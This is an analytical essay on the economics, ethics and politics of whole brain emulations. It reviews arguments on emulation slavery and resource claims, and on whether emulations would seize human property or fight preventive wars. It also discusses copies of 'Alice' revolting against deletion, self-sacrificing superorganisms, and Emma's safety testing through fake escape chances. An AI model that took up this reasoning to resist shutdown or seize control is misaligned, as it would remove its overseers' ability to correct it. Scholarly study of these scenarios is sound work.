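Slavery would be most profitable at the start. While an emulated contract lawyer can earn $100 an hour on a machine that costs $4 an hour, owning her is worth $96 an hour. Once copying has pushed her pay down to $4.10 an hour, owning her is worth only ten cents an hour more than employing her, minus the cost of guarding her. The gain would be larger if fear made her work much harder. If the law forbade ownership in the early years, later employers would have less reason to bring it back. If the law allowed it, slaveholders would hold many of the new economy's first fortunes and would defend slavery.

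Caplan's "large majority" therefore looks too high for complex work, but he is right that much depends on the law. The right to leave may matter most. Hanson writes that the harder it is for workers to change jobs, the more they resemble slaves, and an emulation can't leave unless its landlord hands over the file and deletes the old copy. Consent given at the start is a weaker protection. Bostrom and Shulman warn that one unusually compliant person could copy himself into an enormous exploited underclass.

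### Superhumanly strong claims

Shulman and Bostrom argue that treating emulations as the legal equals of biological humans could itself be disastrous for humans.

Shulman and Bostrom start by assuming that a digital mind could have at least the moral status of a human. They reason that when resources are scarce, a being who would gain more from them has the stronger claim, other things being equal. Doctors follow a similar principle when they give a transplant to the patient whose life it would extend the most. Shulman and Bostrom then argue that digital minds could get far more well-being out of the same resources. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of life instead of one.

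They call a mind with this sort of advantage a super-beneficiary, and list nine ways to become one. Three would apply to ordinary emulations, which could multiply quickly, live cheaply and fit more subjective time into a calendar year. The others mostly require somebody to redesign the mind. It might feel pleasure more of the time, or more intensely than any human can. Its desires might be very easy to satisfy, or unusually strong. It might achieve more and have deeper friendships, or be a more efficient size.

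A simple utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, would conclude that humans should hand everything over to digital minds and perish once no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom don't endorse this, but they think people who reject utilitarianism have a problem too. Two widely accepted principles, equal benefits and freedom to reproduce, could together bankrupt a basic income. If the state spent the money where it did the most good, rather than paying equal benefits, it would fund a year of life for a digital mind before it funded a day for a human.

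Their answer is to share resources very unequally. If super-beneficiaries got 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans got 0.01 per cent, a utilitarian would think it nearly as good as super-beneficiaries getting everything. Humans might think it at least 90 per cent as good as having everything themselves, because the economy would be much larger. This depends heavily on how much the economy grows. A 0.01 per cent share of today's world output would be little more than a dollar per person per year. The economy would have to grow 10,000-fold before that share matched what humans produce now. That would take a little over thirteen months if the economy doubled every month, and about two centuries if it doubled every fifteen years.

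Humans would therefore need a much larger share at first. The *Propositions* also consider a more generous minimum, in which existing humanity controls perhaps 10 per cent of all accessible resources. This is a thousand times the less generous one, so the size of a fair share remains very open.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar objects that humans have reason not to create such beings, but that argument doesn't help once they exist. Many moral theories also forbid taking one person's possessions because somebody else would enjoy them more. That rule would protect a biological human with a large fund, but not a neighbour who lives on state benefits.

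One could instead argue that people are entitled to favour their own kind, as states favour their own citizens. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether that would differ from a doctrine of racial supremacy. They add that a rule favouring members of one's own community would put a digital colleague ahead of a human stranger on the other side of the world. They grant that a difference in nature might justify treating a very alien digital mind differently, but say it can't justify doing so for a close copy of a human.

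The weakest step in the argument, at least for emulations, is the inference that greater numbers justify greater claims. Somebody who makes a thousand copies of himself and then asks for a thousand shares has created the need he wants others to meet. The copies did nothing wrong, which is why Shulman and Bostrom want to require permits or deposits before anyone makes them. Such rules would limit how fast emulations' collective claim could grow.

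The remaining problem is how to keep the bargain once digital minds hold nearly all the wealth. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold it. They acknowledge an ethical concern about shaping a mind's preferences so that it will consent.

### Making a mind safe for others

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, explore that worry through an imaginary emulation named Emma. In 2080, a company called OpenMind builds her from brain scans of thousands of volunteers. She begins as an incoherent average of them and needs the equivalent of millions of years of brain activity before she can think clearly.

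OpenMind then tests whether Emma is safe. It tricks her into believing that she has escaped and offers her fake chances to copy herself or kill her enemies. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory and adjusts her mind. It also puts her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her values hold. This stage lasts about 10 million subjective years, or just under two calendar years. The company then tests copies of Emma in groups for another 10 billion subjective years. After that, it starts selling her, with special editions for armies and totalitarian regimes.

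Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in this story. OpenMind creates Emma for its own purposes, destroys many versions of her, and makes her suffer. It deceives, brainwashes and spies on her. It exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities and gives her no say in the rules she lives under. Bradley and Saad think that anyone who tries to make such a mind safe has to avoid or justify each of these wrongs. They don't claim that Emma's case is typical, or that making such a mind safe must involve wronging it.

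Bradley and Saad argue that OpenMind can't justify harming Emma on the grounds that it gives her enough pleasure to make up for it. They use an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who points out that helping a colleague get a pay rise doesn't entitle you to punch her in the nose. A happy life for the final Emma also doesn't compensate the versions that OpenMind deleted. The company might also say that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise get there first, but if every company reasons like this, they create the race they fear. Emma's consent doesn't justify the harm either, because the company shaped her mind before she could consent and has to keep deceiving her afterwards.

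An emulation of one particular person would avoid some of this. Except in failed early attempts, she would begin with a formed character and an adult's memories, so she would not need millions of years of training. The original person could learn about the confinement and monitoring before the scan and agree to them, as volunteers do for medical trials, although the copy might later change her mind.

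Deception is harder to avoid, since the engineers want to know how she would behave with real power and nobody watching. Societies have the same doubts about their generals, and deal with those doubts mainly by dividing up commands and limiting what any one general can do. They could limit an emulation's speed, copies and access to weapons in the same way. Those limits would still confine and stunt her, but would not require anyone to rewrite her values. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that minds restricted for public safety may be owed compensation, which society could pay after the danger had passed if it kept their files.

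So making a mind safe for others need not involve everything done to Emma, but it probably does involve wronging the mind in some way, or at least leaving it owed something. Choosing what the mind will want looks like the safest method, but it also most weakens any later claim that emulations consented to the rules.

### Why each side could reject the other's government

In the city of one million biological humans and nine million emulations, equal votes would let the emulations choose the government. A biological resident could object without malice that most of these voters didn't exist two years ago, that employers made them and selected their temperaments, and that copies of a few hundred people can now outvote a million. If she also doubted that emulations were conscious, she would think that machines had outvoted the city's people.

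If each copy family had one vote, the biological residents would choose the government. An emulation could then object that a tenth of the city's adults decide how much tax the others pay, whether they may have copies, and whether deleting them is a crime. Both sides believe in government by consent of the governed, but they disagree about who the governed are. A referendum couldn't settle the dispute, because someone would first have to decide who could vote in it.

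Opinion polls might not settle whether the biological humans' government was legitimate either. If biological humans had selected or altered emulations to approve of the arrangement, nearly all emulations would say they approved. Biological humans could sincerely take this as proof that the government was legitimate, while an emulation who had kept her own opinions could just as sincerely take it as proof that the government was a fraud.

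Even if biological humans and emulations had both freely accepted a constitution, it would soon seem much older to the emulations. After one year, an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would have experienced a thousand years under it, and she might wonder why it should bind her. A biological human would see breaking it then as a betrayal by people who had only just signed.

Biological humans and emulations could each have their own government, although segregation might lead to revolt. People who trusted neither government might pay a private agency to protect them. Separate governments would still have to deal with property claims between the two populations. For example, a biological pensioner's savings would consist largely of shares in the machines that emulations run on, and each side would want its own judges to decide what she could do with those shares.

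## Whether emulations would seize human property

If emulations controlled the courts, or could safely ignore them, they might keep a human pensioner's shares. In his 1994 Extropy article, Hanson asked what would happen if emulations refused to repay their loans and took other people's capital by force. He thought they probably wouldn't, for much the same reasons that young workers don't rob the retired. His argument is an analogy with human societies, so evidence about those societies can test parts of it.

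### Why short people don't revolt

Short people could revolt tonight and kill all the tall people. Hanson thinks they don't because blond people might be next, and because some of their best friends are tall. As a list of premises, the argument is roughly this:

1. Most societies contain many groups that could take over by force if their members could coordinate.
2. They rarely do, because one successful seizure would make others more likely and nobody could be sure of staying on the winning side.
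3. Mixing also protects people. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their owners.
4. Emulations who share laws, banks and friendships with biological humans will therefore probably leave human property alone.

Hanson explains the mechanism more fully in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. Organising a seizure takes a lot of effort, so the victims must own enough to make it worthwhile. A well-integrated group would hear about the plan early, retaliate against whoever proposed it and suggest a different victim. Destroying the group would also hurt its customers, relatives and friends. He points out that nobody exterminates retirees or people over 100, although the rest of society could easily do so.

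*The Age of Em* applies this to biological humans, in a passage that Econlib quotes. Humans originally owned everything the emulation economy grew out of, so they could keep land, shares, bonds and patents and live as its retirees. Robbing them would endanger the legal and financial system that emulations also rely on. Hanson acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because emulations don't expect to become biological humans the way today's workers expect to become retirees. But after a useful career that Hanson put at perhaps a subjective century in his interview with MIT IDE, emulations do expect to retire to slower speeds, which would make them about as easy to rob as humans.

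The Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* reproduces a passage in which Hanson also compares living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to offer the locals, so it matters most to her that they obey the law and respect her property.

In the *Virginia Law Review*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a related case for giving AIs in general the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Humans and AIs could then make many small trades that benefit both, which would make peace the better strategy for each side, according to their game-theoretic analysis. A biological pensioner fits this model less well than a worker does, because she has little to trade except the use of her property, and anyone who seized the property would get that use anyway.

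### What happens between groups that live apart

Revolts by ethnic groups are fairly rare, as Hanson's argument requires. Esteban, Mayoral and Ray report that somebody rebelled against the state on behalf of 14 per cent of the 709 ethnic groups listed worldwide. But they also note that more than half of the civil conflicts since the Second World War were ethnic or religious.

The evidence that separation causes revolts is more mixed. In *Segregation and conflict*, Corvalan and Vargas (2015) found that ethnic and language segregation was associated with more civil conflict at every level, from protests to civil war, but religious segregation was not. Conflict was no more likely to break out in segregated societies, but it was more likely to escalate and continue. Hanson's argument is mainly about whether a revolt starts, so these results support his advice to mix the two populations better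 than they support his prediction. However, tests with other measures of segregation do find a link with the outbreak of civil war.

Matuszeski and Schneider find that civil war is more frequent and more severe where members of an ethnic group live clustered together. Clustering and ethnic diversity are linked to more frequent conflict only in countries with unusually straight borders, which suggests that whoever drew them paid little attention to who lived there. Once fighting has begun in a highly polarised society, however, segregation can make it less intense, which fits the record of Hindu–Muslim riots in India in the 1980s and 1990s and of the Bosnian war. A society divided into emulations and biological humans might well be that polarised. These correlations don't establish causation, since people who already distrust each other tend to move apart.

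Integration would also leave a large inequality in place, because opening the same banks to everyone wouldn't change who owned them. *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethno-nationalist Civil War* (Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch, 2011) combined worldwide maps of where ethnic groups live with estimates of local wealth. It found that in highly unequal societies, both rich and poor groups fought more often than groups near the national average. In Hanson's society, most emulations would live near subsistence and biological humans would be collectively rich, so neither population would be near the average.

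How a government treats a group also affects the risk of rebellion. Cederman and colleagues (2020) used records of campaigns of violence against civilians, sorted by the victims' ethnicity. They found that groups whose civilians had been targeted were more likely to start a civil war in later years, and that the effect was larger for groups that had not rebelled before. If emulations regard mass deletion as killing, their past obedience would be weak evidence that they would not rebel afterwards.

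### A very clear dividing line

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. Anyone who breaks the commitment risks punishment unless most of the others break it at the same time, and it is hard to recruit a majority without somebody reporting the plot. People also fear that robbing one minority would set a precedent for robbing others.

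That fear depends on not knowing where the robbery would stop. If short people killed tall people, they would have no obvious reason to spare blonds. But emulations who robbed biological humans could stop at the difference between a computer and a living brain, and an emulation could be confident of never becoming a target. Would-be robbers could also use that difference to identify likely supporters, so they would have less need to recruit in secret. A confiscation law could exempt emulated retirees in a single sentence, which weakens the protection Hanson hopes biological humans would get from resembling those retirees.

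The post recommends blurring the line between humans and machines with many kinds of robots and human-machine mixtures, and with plenty of trade and friendship between the two groups. It also warns against separate laws for each group. It adds that empathy may be what stops people from taking the property of the elderly, and that AI other than emulations might lack it. Emulations would at least start with human sympathies, and the first ones would have living relatives.

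Those sympathies might not last at the speeds Hanson describes. If an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed asks her human brother a question and he answers a minute later, she has waited nearly 17 subjective hours. If they talk once a week, she hears from him every 19 subjective years. She could slow to human speed to visit him, but in an hour she would miss six weeks of life among her colleagues.

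Hanson's later scenario also includes much of the separation that he warned against in 1994, when he thought it unwise to banish emulations to "space, the seas, or the attic". In *The Age of Em*, most emulations would live away from biological humans in dense cities, and settlements owned by rich emulations would separate the two populations further. They would mostly share courts, contracts and investments. The integration argument is therefore less convincing for the fast society that Hanson applies it to than for the first slow, expensive emulations, who could have ordinary friends and colleagues.

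### Caplan's calculation

Even if each generation of emulations is very unlikely to seize human property, the risk could add up over many generations. Caplan argues that a 0.5 per cent chance per generation comes to "around 40%" per human year. He concludes that the first biological humans to meet emulations would probably see their dominance end "with fire and blood".

If every generation faces the same independent risk *p*, the chance of at least one seizure in *n* generations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a risk of 0.5 per cent and 100 generations, this gives 39 per cent, so Caplan's figure is right for that many generations. But at 1,000 times human speed, a calendar year contains only 40 generations of 25 years, and the chance is 18 per cent. Fitting 100 generations into a year would require either a speed of 2,500 times or, at 1,000 times, generations of ten years.

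Emulations don't have children in the usual way, so the length of a generation is a rather arbitrary choice:

| Length of a generation, in subjective years | Generations per calendar year | Chance of seizure in one year | Chance in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 39% | 63% |
| 25 | 40 | 18% | 33% |
| 100 (Hanson's guess at a career) | 10 | 5% | 10% |

Caplan's 0.5 per cent is an illustration rather than an estimate, but it isn't unreasonably high. If the 14 per cent of ethnic groups that Esteban and colleagues count as having rebelled did so over about sixty years, the average risk of rebellion was about 6 per cent per 25-year generation. Caplan's figure would then be right if one rebellion in twelve ended with the rebels taking everything the other side owned.

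The assumption that the risk is constant and independent is harder to defend, because each peaceful generation is some evidence that a society's institutions are sound. Suppose there is a nine in ten chance that the institutions are sound and the risk is zero, and a one in ten chance that they are weak and the risk is 5 per cent per generation. The first generation faces a 0.5 per cent risk, as in Caplan's example. But the chance of a seizure within 40 generations is about 9 per cent instead of 18, and it never exceeds 10 per cent however long the society lasts.

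Caplan expects the risk to rise instead. In a second Econlib post (2016), he argues that within a few of their own generations, emulations would develop their own separate identity and social networks. They would also vastly outnumber biological humans, who would own most of the wealth and do none of the work. If the risk began at 0.5 per cent per generation and grew by a twentieth each generation, the chance of a seizure within 40 generations would be about 46 per cent.

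The property available to seize would shrink relative to the economy over the same period. If human investments doubled every two months in an economy that doubled every month, the human share would fall to an eighth of its starting level within six months. Seizing it might no longer be worth the effort of organising. The temptation would be greatest early on, but emulations would then still have friends and relatives among the biological humans. Emulations could also grow resentful and plot at 1,000 times human speed, but they could not build weapons and power stations that much faster.

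These considerations make any percentage unreliable, but Caplan's general point still holds. If emulations live through 40 generations in a calendar year, keeping the risk of seizure at 1 per cent per calendar year requires a risk of about one in 4,000 per generation. That is roughly one seizure every 100,000 subjective years, and no human system of property has lasted long enough to demonstrate anything close to that reliability.

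Hanson replied that Caplan had misread him as offering more reassurance than he could. He had called a human retirement "a reasonable hope", which is different from telling people not to worry, and he could say little about what would follow an emulation era of a year or two. Caplan answered on Econlib that Hanson's argument implied humans would probably be wiped out one year in, and asked what was wrong with that reasoning. One problem is that the 40 per cent figure is less than half, so it does not support "probably". With a constant risk of 0.5 per cent per generation, a seizure becomes more likely than not only after 139 generations, or about three and a half years at 40 generations a year.

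In his reply, however, Hanson doesn't dispute the risk per generation. The era being short is only limited reassurance, because a biological human aged 40 when it begins would hope to live for decades after it ends. If emulations kept running at the same speed with the same constant risk for 25 years, the chance of avoiding a seizure would be less than 1 per cent.

Caplan doesn't expect any of this, because he thinks employers would choose docile people to copy. He uses the calculation to object to Hanson's assumption that emulations would behave much like the rest of us.

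### Evicting the Alices

Shulman had given a more specific reason for revolt in a 2008 blog post, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) reprint in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. In his example, one of Google's server farms runs millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, all experts in one programming language. A new language replaces it, and copies of another programmer, Bob, who have learned the new language can outbid the Alices for hardware. The Alices earn barely enough to cover their rent, so they have no savings, and they know Google will soon switch them all off.

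Shulman asks whether the Alices would comply, or use "politics, violence, and any means necessary" to get the capital they need to survive. The Alices might find allies, because nearly every other emulation can expect to become obsolete in the same way. He concludes that emulations will probably expropriate the owners of capital unless the owners can reliably secure their obedience, by force or by controlling what emulations want. The Alices would be in conflict with owners in general, including rich emulations, but biological humans would own much of the hardware.

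This is a serious problem for the integration argument. Short people leave tall people alone partly because they fear becoming the next targets. That fear can't deter the Alices, who are already the next targets, and the threat of prison or poverty can't deter them much either.

Hanson answered that people in many poor societies, most of them not totalitarian, had accepted slavery, starvation and the killing of unproductive old people. "When life is cheap, death is cheap," he wrote. But his 1994 article lists slave rebellions among the things that happen when a society segregates its classes, so this acceptance had limits.

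His practical suggestions are better. Landlords could install devices that track and disable hardware due for repossession. They could also introduce new versions slowly and avoid housing many copies who would become obsolete together. Families could train their members in several trades, so that one new programming language wouldn't make them all obsolete. Lenders could choose borrowers who had never revolted, even in simulated revolts designed to tempt them. Other copies of Alice could also own the machines and do the switching off themselves.

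Shulman agreed that such methods could work, but argued that if owners could use them to get whole copy families to accept deletion, a government with a six-month lead could use them to build an obedient emulated population and take control of the world. Hanson found this paranoid, because lenders already repossess cars and employers already check work histories without producing a dictatorship. His comparison with repossession is fair, but running somebody through simulated revolts until you find a copy who never joins one is a much more powerful method than checking a work history.

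The Alices' chance of winning would depend partly on how well they worked together. Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related emulations whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves, and that such groups would coordinate unusually well. Hanson doubts that copies would be so united, pointing out that twins fight. If Shulman is right, a revolt would need far fewer separate decisions, because each family would act as a bloc. With a thousand equally powerful families, 501 would be a majority. But a family whose members accept deletion for its sake won't revolt over losing some of them. It becomes dangerous when the whole family faces obsolescence, as the Alices do.

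Short-lived copies might be less of a threat. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of Hanson's book, calls their deletion "a huge potential source of conflict" because each would be a fully aware person, but adds that they would have only enough energy and computing time for their assigned tasks. That would leave little for planning a rebellion. The Alices, with long careers and millions of colleagues in one building, would have much more opportunity to plan one.

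The simplest remedy may be to let emulations retire. Hanson suggests that lenders might have to promise "immortality in some cheap slow-speed virtual reality", although he expects societies that could avoid such promises without many revolts to have a competitive advantage. That advantage would be small for long-serving workers. If an emulation costs $4 an hour to run at human speed, one working at 1,000 times that speed costs $4,000 an hour. If investments doubled every month and running costs stayed the same, a deposit of about $2,900 would support it in retirement at human speed indefinitely, which is less than the cost of one calendar hour of its work.

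A copy who exists for only five subjective hours costs $20 in total, so nobody would pay $2,900 for its retirement. Retirement at a thousandth of human speed would require a deposit of about $3, but that would still add 15 per cent to the cost of the job. Competition would be much more likely to eliminate retirement for these copies, who would make up most of the population in Hanson's scenario.

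A retired Alice would depend on property law as a biological pensioner does, so she would have good reason to defend it. But to retire, she would first have to give up her fast hardware and then trust the owners to keep running her. If she doubted they would, she might do better to revolt while she was still fast.

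## Why one side might strike first

If Alice revolts while she is still fast, she is doing what states have sometimes done when they expected to grow weaker. Political scientists find such wars puzzling because fighting destroys things. Two sides who can roughly foresee how a war will end should both prefer to divide the stakes that way at the start and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks what stops them from making that deal.

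### Why deals fail

In Fearon's example, two sides have to divide $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. War is therefore worth $30 to each side on average, and both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. If the stake is 1, the first side wins with probability *p*, and war costs the two sides *c*₁ and *c*₂, then both would prefer a deal that gives the first side any share between *p* − *c*₁ and *p* + *c*₂. The width of that range is the total cost of the war, so a more destructive war widens the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting. The result assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake.

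The range disappears if both sides are certain of winning. Each then values war at $80, and no division of $100 gives both of them that much. They can't just compare their forces, because each could gain by bluffing and could lose by revealing its plans. Fearon writes that before the war of 1904, Japan could not convince Russia of its army's quality just by announcing it, and that explaining how it meant to win might have made winning less likely.

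Emulations would be hard to assess too. A government could estimate from their electricity use how many were running, but not what they had invented in the past subjective century. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* predicts such misjudgements between humans and AI systems in general, because the two have never fought, biological and chemical weapons might not affect AI systems, and the two sides might draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Emulations would be less likely than other AI systems to draw different conclusions, because they would reason like people and remember having been biological.

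Some goods are also hard to divide, such as the Spanish throne, which was the subject of the quarrel that set off the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon doubts that this explains many wars, because a side that gives way on one matter can usually get money or a concession on another. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that even an indivisible good leaves room for a deal. If one side has a 60 per cent chance of winning the throne by force, the two could instead draw lots with the same odds, and both would avoid the losses of a war. But whoever lost the draw would still have an army and could fight rather than accept the result. Whether emulations or biological humans should govern a city looks like an indivisible question, but if Powell is right, the harder problem is getting either side to abide by an answer it doesn't like.

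The remaining explanation is that the two sides can't commit to a deal. They may know everything about each other, agree on terms and still fight, if one of them will have good reason to break the terms later and nobody can stop it. Powell thinks commitment problems can explain wars that hidden information can't. For example, Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain of what Hitler wanted and concluding that it was unwilling to let him have it.

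### A preventive attack in numbers

Suppose biological humans and emulations share an income of 100 in each of three periods. A war costs each side 10, and the winner takes all the income from then on. Humans have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war in the first period, but emulations are getting stronger, and the human chance falls to 10 per cent from the second period on. These numbers are invented to illustrate Fearon's and Powell's reasoning.

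War now is worth 0.6 × 300 − 10 = 170 to humans and 0.4 × 300 − 10 = 110 to emulations, a total of 280 out of the 300 available. If emulations could commit to keeping an agreement, any agreement that gave humans between 170 and 190 over the three periods would leave both sides at least as well off as war.

Emulations can give humans the whole 100 in the first period, but without a way to bind themselves, they cannot credibly promise much after that. From the second period on, 200 remains, and emulations could expect 0.9 × 200 − 10 = 170 from fighting for it. They would break any promise that left them with less, so the most they can credibly offer humans later is 30. The best peace is therefore worth 130 to humans, 40 less than war, so humans attack.

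Emulations in this example would like to give a guarantee, and humans would like to accept it. But *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both sides know the guarantee would be worthless once the rising side was dominant. This problem arises even though neither side is greedy, mistaken or badly informed. Fearon adds that the declining side may strike first because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack. If emulations pressed their advantage in the second period, humans would have to settle for about 10 out of 200, since that is all they could then expect from a war.

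Powell gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. A deal fails when the rising side's prospects from war improve, between one period and the next, by more than the two sides save by not fighting. Here the emulations' prospects improve by 60, from 110 to 170, and peace saves only 20. Changing the assumptions can make peace possible, or make the attack much more tempting:

| Change to the example | Value to humans of war now | Most that emulations can credibly offer |
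|---|---|---|
| None | 170 | 130 |
| Human chances fall only to 40% | 170 | 190 |
| Human chances fall in two steps, to 35% and then 10% | 170 | 180 |
| War costs each side 40 instead of 10 | 140 | 160 |
| Income doubles every period, whoever wins | 410 | 170 |
| Income doubles every period, but a war stops the growth | 170 | 350 |

A slower decline in human power reduces the incentive to strike first, because humans are still strong enough in the second period to insist on decent terms. A costlier war also reduces it. This is a reason to let biological humans own shares in the emulation economy, since pensioners with savings in data centres, for example, would lose money if the centres were bombed.

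However, the offers in the table are upper limits. If emulations used all their later bargaining power, humans in each of these cases would do at least as well by attacking. For peace to last, emulations would also need some reason not to use all of that power.

### When strength doubles every month

Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of total military strength, and only the emulations' forces grow. Those forces must become 13.5 times as large, a little under four doublings, for the human chance to fall from 60 to 10 per cent. That would take 56 years at one doubling every 15 years, roughly the pace of today's world economy, but less than four months at Hanson's pace of about one doubling a month.

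States have fought over much slower changes. German leaders in 1914 feared the Russian army's growing strength, and Goldstein lists the Russian reforms due by 1917 among the sudden shifts that made war more likely. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. But Fearon thinks fear of Russia made Germany more willing to risk war in 1914 and did not cause the war by itself.

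Such speed would also make a preventive war harder to organise. Many governments take longer than four months to pass a budget, and humans would gain little by attacking after that. A government that foresaw the problem would probably act early, by closing laboratories or seizing hardware while there were still few emulations. Emulations would mostly want to delay, because at 1,000 times human speed, four months of negotiations would give them more than three subjective centuries to prepare.

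Biological humans therefore seem more likely to strike first. But emulations would have a reason to do so if they expected an attack and going first made a large difference. In Fearon's model, no peaceful division holds if the advantage of going first is greater than the combined cost of the war. In the $100 example, if whoever strikes first wins three times out of four, an attacker can expect $55 after the costs of war. Each side then needs at least $55 to leave the other alone, which adds up to more than the $100 available. Backups in distant cities would make a human first strike less effective, but humans have no backups to weaken a strike by emulations. Fearon thinks a first-strike advantage rarely causes war on its own, since even in July 1914 leaders did not reason this way. More often, it narrows the range of possible deals and so makes other disputes more dangerous.

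It may be hard to find a concession that doesn't change who would win a war. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin apparently thought he needed to defend Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to demand more. Goldstein expects similar trouble over whether AI systems should be allowed to improve themselves and whether humans should be allowed to keep an off-switch. With emulations, the corresponding disputes would be over limits on copying and over who controls the power supply.

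Fearon also argues that a rising side can avoid an attack by giving up some of the sources of its strength. In the worked example, emulations could give humans enough control over electricity to keep the human chance of winning just above 30 per cent. The emulations' best credible offer would then be worth slightly more than the 170 that humans expect from war. But if emulations had to give humans a switch that could turn off every emulation, they would be the side facing a sudden loss of power, and might attack instead.

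### Whether trade would keep the peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) model a war that doesn't require a shift in power. Humans and AI systems with conflicting goals each choose once between attacking and ignoring the other. If neither attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000. Salib and Goldstein think current law creates these incentives, because an owner may delete an AI system at will and the state will back the owner if the system resists.

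A legal right not to be deleted wouldn't reliably change this. In one version, AI systems that obey get 1,500, more than the 1,000 they would get from a war, and humans who make them work get 3,500. The arrangement is fragile because AI systems need more than 1,000 to obey, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer it to leaving them alone. If a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, there isn't enough to satisfy both. AI systems would also have reason to doubt that humans would keep a law that cost them money, and Salib and Goldstein cite Fearon's argument about preventive war as another reason. A contract not to destroy each other would fail too, because the side that was destroyed couldn't sue.

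They argue that the contract rights they favour would avoid the problem of shifting power, because trade creates new wealth. The table above only partly supports this. If a war would stop the economy growing, growth makes a deal possible by giving emulations much more to offer, but if the winner could go on growing alone, growth only increases the gain from winning.

The economic loss from a war would probably depend on who won. Emulated workers do nearly all the work in Hanson's economy, so humans who destroyed them would capture very little of its growth. Emulations who got rid of biological humans would lose some customers and investors but could keep the economy running. Trade would therefore give humans a strong reason not to attack, and emulations a weaker one.

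### An attacker that can afford to lose

These calculations also depend on war harming those who choose it. Shulman questions whether this holds for superorganisms, his term for self-sacrificing groups of related emulations.

Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. A surprise attack by either would destroy the other completely, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's own inhabitants. Inhabitants who care about their own survival would have a powerful reason not to attack, because each would face a 90 per cent chance of death. A superorganism, which routinely deletes and replaces its members, could use what it had seized to rebuild its numbers on new hardware. He thinks it would regard the loss as no worse than normal turnover, so what Fearon calls the cost of war would be close to zero for it.

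If its hardware doubled every month, the surviving tenth would regain full strength in under three and a half months. This assumes that the retaliation spared enough factories and power stations to sustain that pace, and a defender who understood superorganisms would target those instead of the inhabitants. The thought experiment also includes only two powers, whereas a third could attack while the winner was still rebuilding.

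The difference between superorganisms and ordinary emulations may be smaller than Shulman suggests. Even a self-concerned emulation would fear retaliation less than a biological human does if it had a backup outside the blast area. Ordinary copy families would also have good reason to pretend to be superorganisms, because an enemy that doesn't mind losses gets better terms. Humans could mistake an ordinary copy family for a superorganism, or the reverse.

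In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubts that superorganisms would get very large. He points out that teams and firms often share values but nations much less so, and that people who share values can still coordinate badly. Copies who adapt to different jobs will tend to become less alike. A family could prevent this by using only short-lived copies of a single version, but it would lose much of what those copies learned. Hanson also thinks that property, contracts and trade would provide most of the same benefits more cheaply. He grants only that loyal groups of emulations might be somewhat larger than human ones.

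That might be enough for Shulman's scenario. To launch a devastating attack, a superorganism would only have to control one state's weapons, not run a civilisation. The loss of new ideas would also matter less in a missile crew than in a research laboratory.

In his 1994 Extropy article, Hanson saw "no clear military implications" in emulation beyond the speed of the transition and the general risks of change. He treated soldiers with backups as another case of cheaper labour. That doesn't settle whether attack costs less than defence, or how fast an army can grow compared with the economy that pays for it.

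Hanson is right that copying doesn't obviously favour the attacker, but the exception he mentions, rapid change, creates most of the risk. Powell argues that a large and fast enough shift in power can cause a war even between two sides who understand each other perfectly.

Shulman expects speed to matter between states as well. Suppose one state's economy doubles every month, while rules on copying slow its rival to a doubling every two months. If they start equal, the faster economy is eight times as large after six months. The rival can drop its rules, accept a much weaker position or attack early. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong post, uses Fearon's two mechanisms to make a similar argument about states racing to build superintelligent AI.

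### Whether emulation would be safer sooner

If speed is the main danger, the timing of emulation matters. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that earlier emulation is probably safer, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. Hanson argued in 1994 that delay would make the transition more sudden, because computers would keep improving while politicians held emulation back.

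The world's AI chips could run only about 2,000 emulations in 2026. A few thousand slow emulations could hardly overturn the military balance in four months, and governments would have time to make rules while there were few of them. If the necessary scans and learning rules arrived after hardware costs had fallen a thousandfold, the same spending would support 2 million.

Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because the initial population of emulations would then be larger. They call this prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario. A larger population might help because a thousand unrelated copy families would find it harder to act together than three would. But the two recommendations can conflict. If thousands of scans were stored until a missing piece of neuroscience was discovered, and computers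 got cheaper in the meantime, all the scans could start running within weeks of the discovery.

Eckersley and Sandberg's other conclusions depend on computer security. They expect emulation to be more destabilising if computing time is easy to steal. Opening up the technology should make it safer if owners can keep their machines secure, but may add to the danger if they can't. They tentatively favour open research and open-source software.

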